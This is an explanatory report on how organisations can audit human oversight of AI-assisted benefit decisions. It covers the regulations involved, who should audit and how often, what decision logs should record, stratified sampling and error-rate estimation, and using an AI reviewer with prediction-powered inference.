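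M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. Among state laws, California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires recurring review of AI tools that health plans and insurers use to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision, and the insurer must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes. The word "use" gives auditors a reason to examine how doctors respond to the tool, but the law doesn't specify how often these reviews must happen. New York City's bias-audit law requires yearly audits of certain hiring tools, but those audits cover the tools' results for different groups, not how well recruiters check them.

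### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK law gives organisations a different reason to examine their operators. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, is in the chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*. Under this article, a decision counts as solely automated when people had "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. An office can therefore have an operator confirm every claim and still be making solely automated decisions. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. (DUAA stands for the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which introduced them.)

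If a significant decision, such as one about benefits, is solely automated, Article 22C requires the office to tell claimants about it and to let them make representations, contest it and have a person intervene. Under Article 22B, the office may not use sensitive data, such as the medical information in a disability claim, for such a decision unless it meets one of a few conditions, for example that the claimant has explicitly consented. If an operator is meaningfully involved, neither article applies, although the office still has its other duties under data protection law.

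The statute doesn't define meaningful involvement, beyond requiring people to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. ICO has proposed an interpretation in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), a term it uses for solely automated decisions with significant effects. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five conditions for meaningful involvement. The person should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and should take the relevant data into account.

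The ICO expects operators to meet these conditions every time they make a decision about a person. It rejects ad hoc spot-checking as a substitute because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Auditing a sample of past cases therefore can't replace the operator's check of each claim, but it is a sensible way for the office to find out whether operators carry out that check. In the draft, the ICO also asks organisations to record how the operator was involved, which would help with such an audit.

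Suppose auditors at the benefits office estimate that operators confirmed 5% of the accepted recommendations, or 1,840 claims a quarter, without opening the documents. On the ICO's interpretation, these were probably solely automated decisions, and the office owed each claimant the safeguards in Article 22C. If the office can't tell from its log which claims these were, it would have to offer the safeguards to everybody or make sure that operators open the documents.

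Neglect of this kind may also affect mainly one group of people. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that use AI to score job applicants. Most believed that the scores only supported their hiring managers' decisions, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager studies the applicants whom the tool marks "green" and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the "red" rejections solely automated, even though the manager gave other applicants proper attention. The report doesn't include the number of employers that worked like this, so auditors can't use it to estimate how common the practice is. They do have good reason to examine recommended refusals separately from recommended grants.

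It is also a reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The employers in the recruitment study would presumably have answered similarly, since most believed their managers were making the decisions.

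### What the ICO expects organisations to review

The ICO's draft covers recurring review in less detail than the operator's role. *What else do we need to consider?* (ICO, 2026) encourages organisations to think about "manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions" for bias or discriminatory effects. They might then adjust thresholds, retrain the model or add human oversight. The regulator doesn't suggest a sample size or an interval. It frames the exercise as a check on the system's results, so an organisation could follow the advice exactly and learn nothing about its operators.

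Organisations that make solely automated decisions should also analyse what happens when people ask for a human review. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), if reviewers regularly change challenged decisions, there may be a problem with the system. This information is useful and easy to collect, but it covers only the decisions that people challenged.

The ICO has been more specific elsewhere. In recruitment, it expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. A monthly interval is unusually precise for this field. In 2019, the ICO wanted regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and could not show they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This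 is close to an oversight audit because it considers both how often reviewers agree with the AI and whether there is evidence that they checked its work.

The guidance is still unfinished. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expected a final version that summer. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November on online advertising, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps. (The regulator had formally become the Information Commission by then, but it still used the initials ICO.) The draft is therefore probably the best indication of its position, though the details are likely to change.

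Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Mondaq doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027. Once it does, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that determine whether particular kinds of cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

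### No sample size, error tolerance or test of operators

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | How often | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging and the means for people to oversee the system | Throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 for benefits systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
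| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, assign competent overseers, keep logs for at least six months | No fixed interval for monitoring | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on performance, partly from deployers | Throughout the system's life | Same dates; guidance due by 2 September 2027 |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Monitor the system, review its use, train and assess operators, use feedback | "Periodic" | Documented by 3 April 2026 |
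| California SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers | Review the tool's performance, use and outcomes | "Periodically" | January 2025 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Organisations that make significant decisions about people | Involve a person meaningfully or provide safeguards | For every decision | 5 February 2026 |

None of these rules sets a number of cases to review or an error rate that should trigger action, or requires an organisation to measure whether its operators catch the AI's mistakes. Leaving out the numbers is defensible because the same articles of the AI Act apply to systems that grade exams and systems that assess asylum claims, and a sample size that suits one could be quite wrong for the other. A fixed number could also limit how much organisations review, since they tend to treat a legal minimum as all they need to do.

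A very weak review can meet the requirement. If 2% of the recommendations that operators accept at the benefits office are wrong, 736 people a quarter receive a wrong decision that an operator has confirmed. An auditor who reopens 20 accepted recommendations at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding no errors. The office could then truthfully report that it had carried out its periodic review and found nothing wrong.

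An office can write its own figures into documents that the rules already require. In the US, the impact assessment must contain a schedule and procedures for reassessment, where the office could state a sample size. In the UK, an organisation that makes significant decisions through systematic and extensive profiling must carry out a data protection impact assessment, where it could record the error rate it will tolerate. An EU office could ask its supplier to include a regular test of operators in the instructions for use, which Article 26 would then oblige the office to follow.

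## Choosing the auditors, the schedule and the records

Since the rules leave the details open, the benefits office must decide which part of the process to audit, who will audit it and how often. It must also decide early what to record in the decision log, because auditors can't later recover information that nobody recorded.

### The scope

The narrowest option is to audit only the AI tool. Auditors take a set of claims, work out the right answer to each and count how often the tool recommended it. This is fairly cheap and easy to repeat but, like testing before deployment, it leaves out the operators.

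An audit of the operator's decision covers both the recommendation and what the operator did with it. It starts from the claim as it appeared on the operator's screen, so it can miss earlier mistakes. Suppose a clerk scans only the first page of a two-page payslip. The system recommends refusing the claim, and the operator reads the scanned page and agrees. Both handled the available evidence correctly, but the claimant still loses the money. The audit would also miss people who gave up halfway through the online form, since no operator decided their claims.

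In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends a wider review that covers everyone with an important role in a case, including interpreters and the staff who help to develop the evidence. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in a draft report to ACUS with the same title, note that support staff at the US Social Security Administration may write the first draft of a judge's decision, so reviewers who look only at the judge's work may not find out who made an error or at what stage. They add that the judge may also disregard the reviewers' feedback, believing that nothing will improve while the drafts are poor. Operators who keep receiving half-scanned payslips could reasonably react the same way.

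Auditors who follow each claim from the post room to the payment would have a good chance of finding the missing page, but they would get through far fewer claims. If reopening a decision takes one hour and following a claim all the way through takes five, 400 hours will cover 400 decisions or 80 complete claims.

A broad scope can also become vague. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed research on audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health. They recommend a precise scope because the results of a vague inspection can be hard to understand or act on. For example, they suggest asking whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than asking "Is there bias?" The benefits office could ask whether it refused anyone who met the income rule, judging by the evidence it had or should have requested.

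A sensible compromise is to audit operators' decisions and trace each wrong one back to where the error began. Once a year, auditors could also follow a small number of claims through the whole process, including some that people abandoned. Audits should include the most experienced operators. Ho and colleagues point out that even diligent, long-serving adjudicators develop mental shortcuts, which save time but can lead to decisions that no longer comply with policy.

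### Who should carry out the audit

An organisation that sets the scope of an audit alone can leave out anything it doesn't want examined. Raji and colleagues describe two audits of companies that sell AI hiring tools. Pymetrics helped to frame the questions for its audit, which the auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue commissioned its own audit, controlled the scope and managed the public communication of the results. Auditors should therefore have influence over the scope, and the office has to choose people who will use that influence.

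According to Ho and colleagues, reviewers need experience of the kind of decision they are judging, the respect of the people they review and a willingness to judge independently. It is hard to find one person with all three. A team leader knows which local employers issue confusing payslips, can open every file and can talk to the operator the same afternoon. But a team leader with a weekly target for decided claims has a reason not to discover that operators are skipping documents. Colleagues who review each other may go easy on their friends, although requiring reviewers to withdraw from their friends' cases would help.

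An internal audit department can better resist this pressure because it is outside the operators' chain of command. But its auditors may know little about benefits, and operators may distrust reviewers who seem remote from their daily workload. The office could assign a few experienced operators from another region to the internal audit team for a year or two. They would need protected time for the work. Ho and colleagues note that quality reviewers at the Social Security Administration struggled to conduct reviews because they were under pressure to be productive.

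Skilled internal reviewers with full access may still fail to improve decisions. For nearly 15 years, a full-time team of attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the opinion went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 cases in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019) and found that these reviews had no appreciable effect on the number of appeals or reversals. They blame the programme's design, because the board also used the reviews to measure its own accuracy, and getting a good score conflicted with correcting errors. GAO later found shortcomings in how the board calculates the accuracy rate it publishes. The benefits office should not judge its auditors, or the manager they report to, by a number that gets worse whenever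 they find a mistake.

EDPS recommends regular external audits of human oversight. Auditors should examine how heavily operators rely on the system and whether operators would decide better if they formed their own view before seeing its output. They should also check whether the interface gives operators enough time and information to intervene, and whether training and workplace culture encourage operators to challenge the system. Insiders would find the culture especially hard to study, because an operator whose manager discourages overrides is unlikely to tell another manager.

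EDPS doesn't compare external and internal auditors, but Raji and colleagues cite evidence from other industries that auditors do better when they don't depend on the organisation they audit. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental audits were more accurate when the government paid the auditors from a common pool than when the audited firms paid them. Vehicle owners were less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had given them bad results. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. None of this evidence concerns AI-assisted decisions, but a consultancy that hopes to keep its contract with the benefits office has a similar incentive to be lenient.

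Hiring an outside firm is therefore not enough. Raji and colleagues think an outside audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit if the organisation selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see and has to do little about the results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists possible safeguards, including a ban on auditors selling other services to their clients, legal liability for false assurance and government selection of auditors. Government selection seems feasible for a public benefits office, because a national audit institution could choose the auditors and pay them from a central fund. The institution would also have to watch for large firms subcontracting to smaller ones for their specialist knowledge. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the consequences of this for rigour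 and independence are unclear.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence for themselves. Raji and colleagues cite a study of PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose monitoring audits omitted several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Auditors of the benefits office should select claims directly from the log and choose which operators to interview.

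Replacing auditors regularly might stop them from becoming too friendly with the office, but each new auditor has to learn how it works. The evidence for mandatory rotation is mixed. One study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the partner in charge, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change.

US bank regulators put less weight on independence than EDPS does. In April 2026 they revised their guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. The *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the new text emphasises the quality of a review more than strict organisational independence. This makes sense where only a bank's own staff understand a complicated model. The benefits office has a weaker case for relying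 on insiders, because plenty of people outside it understand its income rules.

The office could combine all three kinds of auditor. Team leaders would carry out weekly reviews, internal auditors would carry out the regular audit, and every second year an outside body would reassess some of the claims the internal auditors had already judged. If the outside body found many errors that the internal auditors had missed, the office would have reason to doubt its earlier audits as well.

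### How often to audit

The bank regulators' revision also changed the schedule. The old guidance, first issued in 2011, had led banks to spend heavily on periodic reviews of their models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports industry feedback that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the regulators intended, especially for community banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), one regulator's bulletin announcing the revision, describes a "risk-based approach" instead. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* adds that annual reviews are no longer required, although banks may choose to keep them for some models.

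The benefits office should set a maximum interval between audits for each AI system, because a busy organisation with no fixed date can postpone an audit indefinitely. The interval should be shorter where mistakes do more damage. A system that recommends refusing people's income support might need an audit every quarter, while one that suggests which team should handle a change of address could wait a year.

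Suppose the office audits its decisions in the first week of each January. At the start of the second week, the supplier installs an update that makes the system count some payslips twice. Operators do not notice, so the office wrongly refuses 1% of all claims, or about 31 of the roughly 3,077 it decides each week. The next annual audit would start 51 weeks after the update, after about 1,570 wrong refusals. A quarterly audit would start after 12 weeks and about 370 wrong refusals. If the update prompted an audit two weeks later, there would be about 60 wrong refusals before it started. The totals would keep rising while the auditors worked, and they would find the fault only if their sample included some affected claims.

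The office therefore needs triggers, events that start an audit outside the normal schedule. The most obvious trigger is a model update, but the office has to know about the update to act on it. Its contract should require the supplier to announce every change, including those the supplier considers minor.

A policy change should also trigger an audit. If the income limit rises in April, the system may keep applying the old one, and experienced operators may do the same out of habit.

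A shift in the override rate is a less dependable trigger because it works best when operators are already catching the fault and may not work at all when they miss it. In the example, operators confirmed all the wrong refusals, so the rate would have stayed at 8%. If the system had recommended 62 wrong refusals a week and operators had caught half of them, weekly overrides would have risen from about 246 to 277, and the override rate from 8% to 9%.

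A cluster of complaints can point to a fault that operators have missed. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. They also cite research showing that people in low-income and minority communities are less likely to report problems with their streets to the city. The benefits office should investigate when several claimants complain about the same thing, but a lack of complaints isn't a reason to postpone a scheduled audit.

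The office should write down in advance what will trigger an audit. Otherwise, a manager who is short of staff may decide each time that the audit can wait. The triggers could be any model update, any change to the income rules, a one-point change in the override rate that lasts two weeks, or five similar complaints in a month.

Operators will usually know when a scheduled audit is coming. A study of 205 hospitals in England, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that patients considered the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Oversight auditors can reduce this effect by selecting claims from every week since the last audit, not just the week of the audit.

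### What the decision log has to contain

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of AI agents, distinguishes logs from audit records. Software produces a log as it runs, whereas an audit record has to meet requirements on retention, access, integrity and accountability. Under the proposal, a human decision is evidence, and its record should include who made it, with what authority, what information they had in front of them, when they decided and what they changed.

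*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automatically finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, checks whether logs identify the operator but doesn't mention what the operator decided. The logging guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention the operator's decision either.

The benefits office needs the following fields:

| Field | What to record | What auditors can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
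| Case identifier | A number that links the entry to the claim and its documents | Reopen the claim and make a reference judgement |
| Model version | The version and settings that produced the output | Compare error rates before and after an update |
| Output and confidence | The recommendation and any confidence score, as the operator saw them | Measure the AI's accuracy, or check whether operators take more care when the system is uncertain |
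| Provisional view | The operator's answer before seeing the output, where feasible | Estimate how often the output changed the operator's mind, and whether for the better |
| Final decision | What the operator did and when, with a code for the operator | Calculate the override rate, or count the errors that operators corrected and introduced |
| Reason | A short explanation of the decision | Group mistakes by their cause |
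| Time spent | The time between opening the claim and deciding it | Identify decisions that were too fast for anyone to have read the file |
| Later outcome | Appeals, corrections and recovered overpayments | Check the auditors' own judgements against later evidence |

A date doesn't always identify the model version. If the supplier releases an update to half of the operators first, two people may use different versions on the same afternoon.

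The log also needs more than two options for the final decision. In an air-traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, controllers can accept, override or modify a recommendation, ask someone else to verify it, or escalate a problem to technical support. A benefits operator might likewise grant a smaller amount or ask for another payslip. If the log offers only "accept" and "override", one team may record a request for a payslip as an override while another doesn't, and auditors won't be able to compare their override rates.

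The office should ask operators for reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they override it. It probably shouldn't do this for all 36,800 accepted recommendations a quarter, because many operators would soon just type "agree". Requiring a reason for every refused claim would focus the effort on the decisions where a mistake harms the claimant most.

The provisional view is the most informative field, but it takes the most work to record. The operator reads the documents and enters "grant" or "refuse" before the system reveals its recommendation. If the operator enters "grant", sees "refuse" and then refuses the claim, the system probably changed the operator's mind. Without this field, an auditor would see only that the operator and the system agreed.

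To detect automation bias, EDPS suggests asking operators for their own decision before they see the system's recommendation, at least where the task isn't urgent. If this adds four minutes to each claim, it would take the benefits office about 2,700 hours a quarter, or about 270 if the office did it for a random tenth of claims. But forming a view first can itself reduce automation bias, so operators may be more careful with these claims than with the rest. Some may also enter any decision just to see the recommendation.

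Time spent is a weak sign of attention. The software measures how long a claim stays open, but the operator may be doing something else during that time. An experienced operator may need only 40 seconds for a simple claim that a beginner could study for ten minutes and still misunderstand. Operators who know they are being timed can also leave a claim open longer before confirming the recommendation. Only very short times provide much information. An operator who confirms a refusal four seconds after opening an eleven-page file can't have read it in that time, though they may have discussed the case with a colleague earlier. Auditors should use short times to decide which claims to read, and should not treat long times as evidence of a proper review.

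The office should keep each entry until the auditors have finished with it and the office has acted on their findings, even if this takes longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

### Objections to logging operators

The log also records in detail how each employee works, and managers could use it to make employees work faster. EDPS describes the effect of such pressure in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their performance targets put volume before accuracy. A manager at the benefits office who could see how long each operator spent on a claim might apply the same pressure.

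A more serious objection is that logging could cause the behaviour it is meant to detect. EDPS argues that operators can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. If they expect someone to question every override, their safest choice is to agree with the AI. The office can reduce this incentive by examining agreements as closely as overrides.

Managers might also use reviews to influence claim outcomes. In 1984 a US court criticised a quality review programme at the Social Security Administration for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", the share of claims that judges granted. According to Ho and colleagues, the court suggested that the agency was using the programme to lower those rates and not necessarily to improve quality. A benefits office under pressure to save money could similarly push approvals down by questioning only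 the operators who grant the most claims.

The log also affects claimants' privacy, because copying their medical records and payslips into it creates a second store of sensitive information. The office can avoid most of this copying by recording a link to each document and a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If the document changes later, the code no longer matches, so auditors can tell whether they are looking at the version the operator saw.

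For staff, the main safeguard is a limit on how the organisation uses the records. ACUS recommends that agencies not use information from quality reviews in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters. The Social Security Administration's internal appeals body can select decisions for review because they involve particular issues or facts, but not because they come from a particular judge or office. The benefits office could replace operators' names with codes, let only the auditors match the codes to names and give managers results for whole teams. It could also agree with staff representatives not to use the log for discipline unless it suspects fraud or other serious misconduct.

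These safeguards help, but they can't make operators anonymous. In a team of five, a manager can often guess who handled a particular claim. ACUS also wants reviewers to give individual feedback, both positive and negative, and the ICO expects organisations to be able to deal with a "rogue" reviewer. Somebody therefore has to be able to look up a name, and operators have to trust that person to respect the agreement. Operators are more likely to trust them if the office responds to a missed error by examining the workload, training and screen design, as EDPS recommends, before it considers blaming the operator.

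If staff still object, the office should give up the time field first. Operators are likely to resent it most, and auditors learn the least from it. The operator code is much harder to give up, because without it auditors could not tell whether one person had made twenty similar mistakes or twenty people had each made one.

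## Drawing a sample of decisions

The decision log doesn't show whether a decision was right, so auditors have to reopen claims and judge them again. At an hour per claim, a quarter's 40,000 claims would need almost 90 full-time reviewers. Auditors instead reopen a few hundred claims and use them to estimate how many of the rest were decided wrongly.

### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

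In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection. Auditors take the full list of claims from the log and have a computer pick, say, 600 at random. The share of errors among those 600 is an unbiased estimate of the share among all the office's claims, which means it would be right on average over many repeated draws. Auditors can also calculate how far off a single draw is likely to be.

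A bigger office doesn't need a proportionally bigger sample, because 600 random claims give almost as precise an error rate for 400,000 decisions as for 40,000. Halving the margin of error, though, takes four times as many claims.

Auditors have to review the claims the computer picked, even those that are difficult to review. For example, they might draw 400 claims, find 12 errors in 380 of them and be unable to locate the files for the other 20. The error rate in the sample is 3% if all 20 missing decisions were right and 8% if all 20 were wrong. Replacing these claims with ones whose files are easy to find would hide this uncertainty. It could also make the error rate look too low, because careless scanning could cause both a missing file and a wrong decision.

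To draw a stratified sample, auditors divide the claims into groups, called strata, and take a random sample from each. The benefits office could use accepted and overridden recommendations as its strata. A simple random sample of 600 claims would contain only about 48 overrides, too few to learn much about them. By sampling overrides separately, the auditors can review 200 of them.

The best strata depend on what the auditors want to estimate. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018) develops stratified samples for audits of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Those audits estimate the total dollar value of errors in claims, so it makes sense to group claims by amount and review more of the large ones. An error rate, by contrast, gives a mistake over one week's heating allowance the same weight as one over a year's rent.

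In risk-based sampling, auditors review more decisions where errors are likely or especially harmful, such as refusals to which the system assigned low confidence. If they pick only claims that look suspicious, they may find many errors, but they can't tell how common errors are overall. Estimating that rate requires every claim to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. GAO's *Statistical Sampling* includes one such method, in which a case's chance of selection is proportional to its size.

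The auditors then weight each reviewed claim by one divided by its chance of selection. If they review one in 10 low-confidence refusals and one in 180 other claims, an error in a low-confidence refusal counts as 10 errors and an error elsewhere counts as 180. One more error found among the other claims would add 180 wrong decisions to the estimated total, so focusing too heavily on risky claims can make the estimated overall error rate very unstable.

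A computer can also adjust the risks during the audit. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates a model's predictions after each human review and uses them to choose the next case. Every remaining case keeps a minimum chance of selection, and the final estimate corrects for the unequal chances. In tests on eight datasets, the method was usually more efficient than an earlier adaptive one, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform random sampling, were mixed. An office conducting its first audit should probably use fixed strata, which are much easier to explain and check.

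### The benefits office's sample

The office's auditors review 400 of the 36,800 accepted recommendations and 200 of the 3,200 overrides, and count the final decisions that were wrong.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Decisions per reviewed case | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36,800 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 92 | 1,104 |
| Overridden | 3,200 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 16 | 480 |
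| All | 40,000 | 600 | 42 | 3.96% (weighted) | | 1,584 |

To get the overall rate, they weight each group's error rate by its share of all decisions:

0.92 × 3% + 0.08 × 15% = 3.96%

This amounts to about 1,584 wrong decisions in the quarter. A different random draw would have produced a somewhat different number, so the auditors also calculate the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies between draws:

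√(0.92² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 400 + 0.08² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 2.4% to 5.5%. If the auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The interval corresponds to between about 950 and 2,200 wrongly decided claims.

If the office tolerates an error rate of up to 5%, or 2,000 wrong decisions a quarter, the best estimate is comfortably below the limit, but the interval extends past it. A manager who reports only "3.96%, within tolerance" is overstating what the audit found.

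Dividing 42 errors by 600 reviews without applying the weights gives an error rate of 7%, or 2,800 wrong decisions. This is too high because overrides make up a third of the sample but only 8% of the office's work. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of cases in the sample. With the same error rates, 500 accepted cases and 100 overrides would give about 5%, and 300 of each would give 9%. A manager could therefore make the office appear more accurate by asking for fewer overrides in the next sample.

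In this example, stratifying left the margin of error for the overall rate at about 1.6 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 600. The most precise split for estimating that rate would have been roughly 510 accepted cases and 90 overrides. Stratifying did improve the estimate for overrides, giving a margin of about 5 points instead of the 10 the auditors would have had with 48 cases. This is useful if they want to know what overrides contribute, but an office interested only in its overall error rate should review fewer overrides.

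### Why complaints or overrides aren't enough

Auditing only overrides and complaints would overstate the office's error rate, because errors are more common in those cases. If the auditors had reviewed only overrides and applied the 15% error rate to the whole office, they would have estimated 6,000 wrong decisions, almost four times the weighted figure. They would also have missed every wrong recommendation that an operator accepted, and these account for about 70% of the estimated errors.

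Complaints are a worse sample, because they can make the error rate look either far too high or far too low. If 300 claimants complain in a quarter and auditors uphold 90 of the complaints, the error rate among complaints is 30%. Dividing the same 90 errors by all 40,000 decisions gives about 0.2%. Neither number is close to 4%, and no weighting can fix this, since nobody knows how likely people were to complain when their decisions were wrong.

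Drug regulators have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that analysts often divide the number of reports by an estimate of how many people took the drug. Hammad and colleagues consider this rate a rough proxy at best. Doctors and patients fail to report many side effects, while media attention and lawsuits can produce a rush of reports without any change in the drug. A newspaper article about the benefits office could likewise double its complaints in a week when its decisions were no worse than usual.

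Auditors should still read complaints, but they should report what they find there separately from the estimated error rate.

### Rare errors

Some mistakes are serious enough to matter even if they almost never happen. The office might refuse a claim because the system read another person's file. If auditors check 300 random claims for this mistake and find none, it may still be happening in claims they didn't check.

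If auditors find no cases of a mistake in a random sample of n claims, they can conclude only that the mistake is fairly rare. If its true rate is p, the chance that one random claim is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". With no errors in 300 claims, the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%, which would still be 400 people a quarter.

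The rule comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic complications. None of the published series they examined included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. They calculated that the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the series. The rule is an approximation that works well for samples above 30. Even with 20 cases, it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact value of 14%.

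Auditors need this rule because the usual formula fails when a sample contains no errors. The observed error rate is then zero, so the standard error is also zero and the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximate methods can't be applied in this situation.

The rule can also make an office look riskier than it is when auditors apply it to many small groups. Suppose an office has ten equally large teams, and auditors review 60 claims from each and find no errors. Each team would get an upper limit of 5%. Averaging these limits gives 5% for the office, although 600 error-free claims support a limit of 0.5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this accumulated overestimation as one of the rule's main shortcomings. The auditors should calculate the office's limit from all 600 claims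 together.

The rule also gives the sample size needed to find a rare error. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, notes that researchers need 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs once in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to claims at the benefits office, where an error at that rate would affect about 40 people a quarter. Reviewing 3,000 claims would occupy six or seven full-time reviewers for the whole quarter, but a random sample of 600 has only a 45% chance of including at least one such error.

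Auditors might also dismiss a single case as a one-off. To have a 95% chance of seeing two, they would need about 4,700 claims.

GAO covers "discovery sampling", in which auditors choose a sample large enough to have a good chance of finding at least one error if errors exceed a given rate. Auditors can also combine samples over time, much as Onakpoya suggests combining data on rare side effects from several trials. Together, four quarterly random samples of 600 have a 91% chance of including at least one instance of an error that occurs once in 1,000. Combining samples works only if the fault lasts all year and each audit checks for it in the same way. A faulty update that the supplier removes after six weeks would affect only some of the claims in one of the four samples.

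### An AI reviewer on every case

Human reviewers are the expensive part of an audit, so an office might use a second AI system, such as a language model, to read every finished claim and flag decisions that look wrong. The share of claims flagged isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate, because the second system also makes mistakes. But auditors can measure those mistakes by having human reviewers check a random sample of the claims, and then correct the estimate.

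Suppose the AI reviewer flags 6.0% of all 40,000 claims, or 2,400. Auditors also draw a separate random sample of 600 and judge those claims without looking at the flags. They find 24 errors (4.0%), while the AI reviewer has flagged 39 of the 600 (6.5%). In the sample, then, it overstated the error rate by 2.5 points. The auditors subtract this from its rate for the whole office:

6.0% − (6.5% − 4.0%) = 3.5%

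The corrected estimate is about 1,400 wrong decisions. This is fewer than the 4.0% error rate human reviewers found in the sample would imply, because the AI reviewer flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the office's decisions. The sample probably contained slightly more wrong decisions than usual, so the calculation adjusts for that.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to many kinds of estimate. For an average, as the paper acknowledges, the calculation is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. It requires no assumption about how good the AI reviewer is, but the human-reviewed cases must be a random sample, and it treats the human judgements as correct.

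The AI reviewer also must not have learned from the cases that auditors use to correct it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested this in simulations with 200 human-labelled cases. When the model had learned from those cases and nobody adjusted for it, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87.1% of the time. Standard adjustments raised this to about 94%.

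An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the AI reviewer flagged 18 of the 24 errors that the humans found, along with 21 correct decisions. The 95% interval around the corrected 3.5% is then about 1.8% to 5.2%. The humans' 600 reviews alone would have given 2.4% to 5.6%, so the 40,000 AI reviews the office paid for made its estimate slightly less precise.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the AI reviewer less weight when it is less accurate. With these numbers the best weight is about 0.44, so the auditors subtract 0.44 times the half-point difference between the AI's two rates from their own 4.0%. They get 3.8%, with an interval of 2.5% to 5.1%. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the AI reviewer is biased. With a suitable weight, it is at least as precise as human reviews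 alone.

How much work this saves depends on how strongly the AI's flags correlate with the human judgements. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of human reviews an organisation can save is roughly R², the square of that correlation. In the example R² is 0.32, so the AI reviewer saves about a third of the human work, and auditors still have to do the rest.

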